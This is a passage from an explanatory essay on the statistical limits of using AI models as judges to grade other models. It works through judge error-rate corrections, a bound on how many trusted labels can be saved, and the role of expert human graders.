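Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 76% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.76 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. But a stronger model may make more convincing mistakes. If its accuracy is 95% and the judge accepts 60% of its wrong answers, the same formula gives 98%, which misses more than half of the errors. The researchers would have to measure the judge's error rates again for each new model, which requires labels they can trust.

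In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied methods in which a model judges every answer and a smaller set of trusted labels corrects the judge's bias. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

Suppose the judge and the model it grades each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, but never the same ones, and the judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees. It will mark 20% of the answers wrong, and half of those marks will be mistakes. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the share of trusted labels saved is the square of the correlation between its marks and the truth, which is 44% here. A study that needed 1,000 trusted labels would still need about 560. As both models improve, the saving approaches but never exceeds 50%.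 A judge that is only as accurate as the systems it grades therefore can't replace a large set of trusted labels.

One way around the limit is to give the judge better information than the system had. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted incorrect math answers in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve at least some of those problems when asked separately. When it solved each problem first and graded with its own answer in view, it failed in only 3 of 20. An answer from a reliable outside source should help more, since a model's own solution can be wrong. Soboroff also allows that a judge trained on human judgments for the same searches can usefully measure systems that haven't seen those judgments.

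Researchers can also separate the people who provide the baseline from those who write the answer key. On a standardized test, a model can score higher than the human test-takers because the test-takers didn't write the answer key. One version of the alternative annotator test does this by comparing the answers of the model and of less expert people with those of a single expert. Like the Redgrave study, it can't show whether the model is better than that expert.

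Some tasks have no answer key, so the only option left is to ask better experts. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of leading models on decisions that European executives face, used human experts because its authors found human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended work. But another group of experts would give different scores, and the original group may not be available when the next model comes out. The researchers might have to repeat the whole study to compare that model fairly with the old ones.
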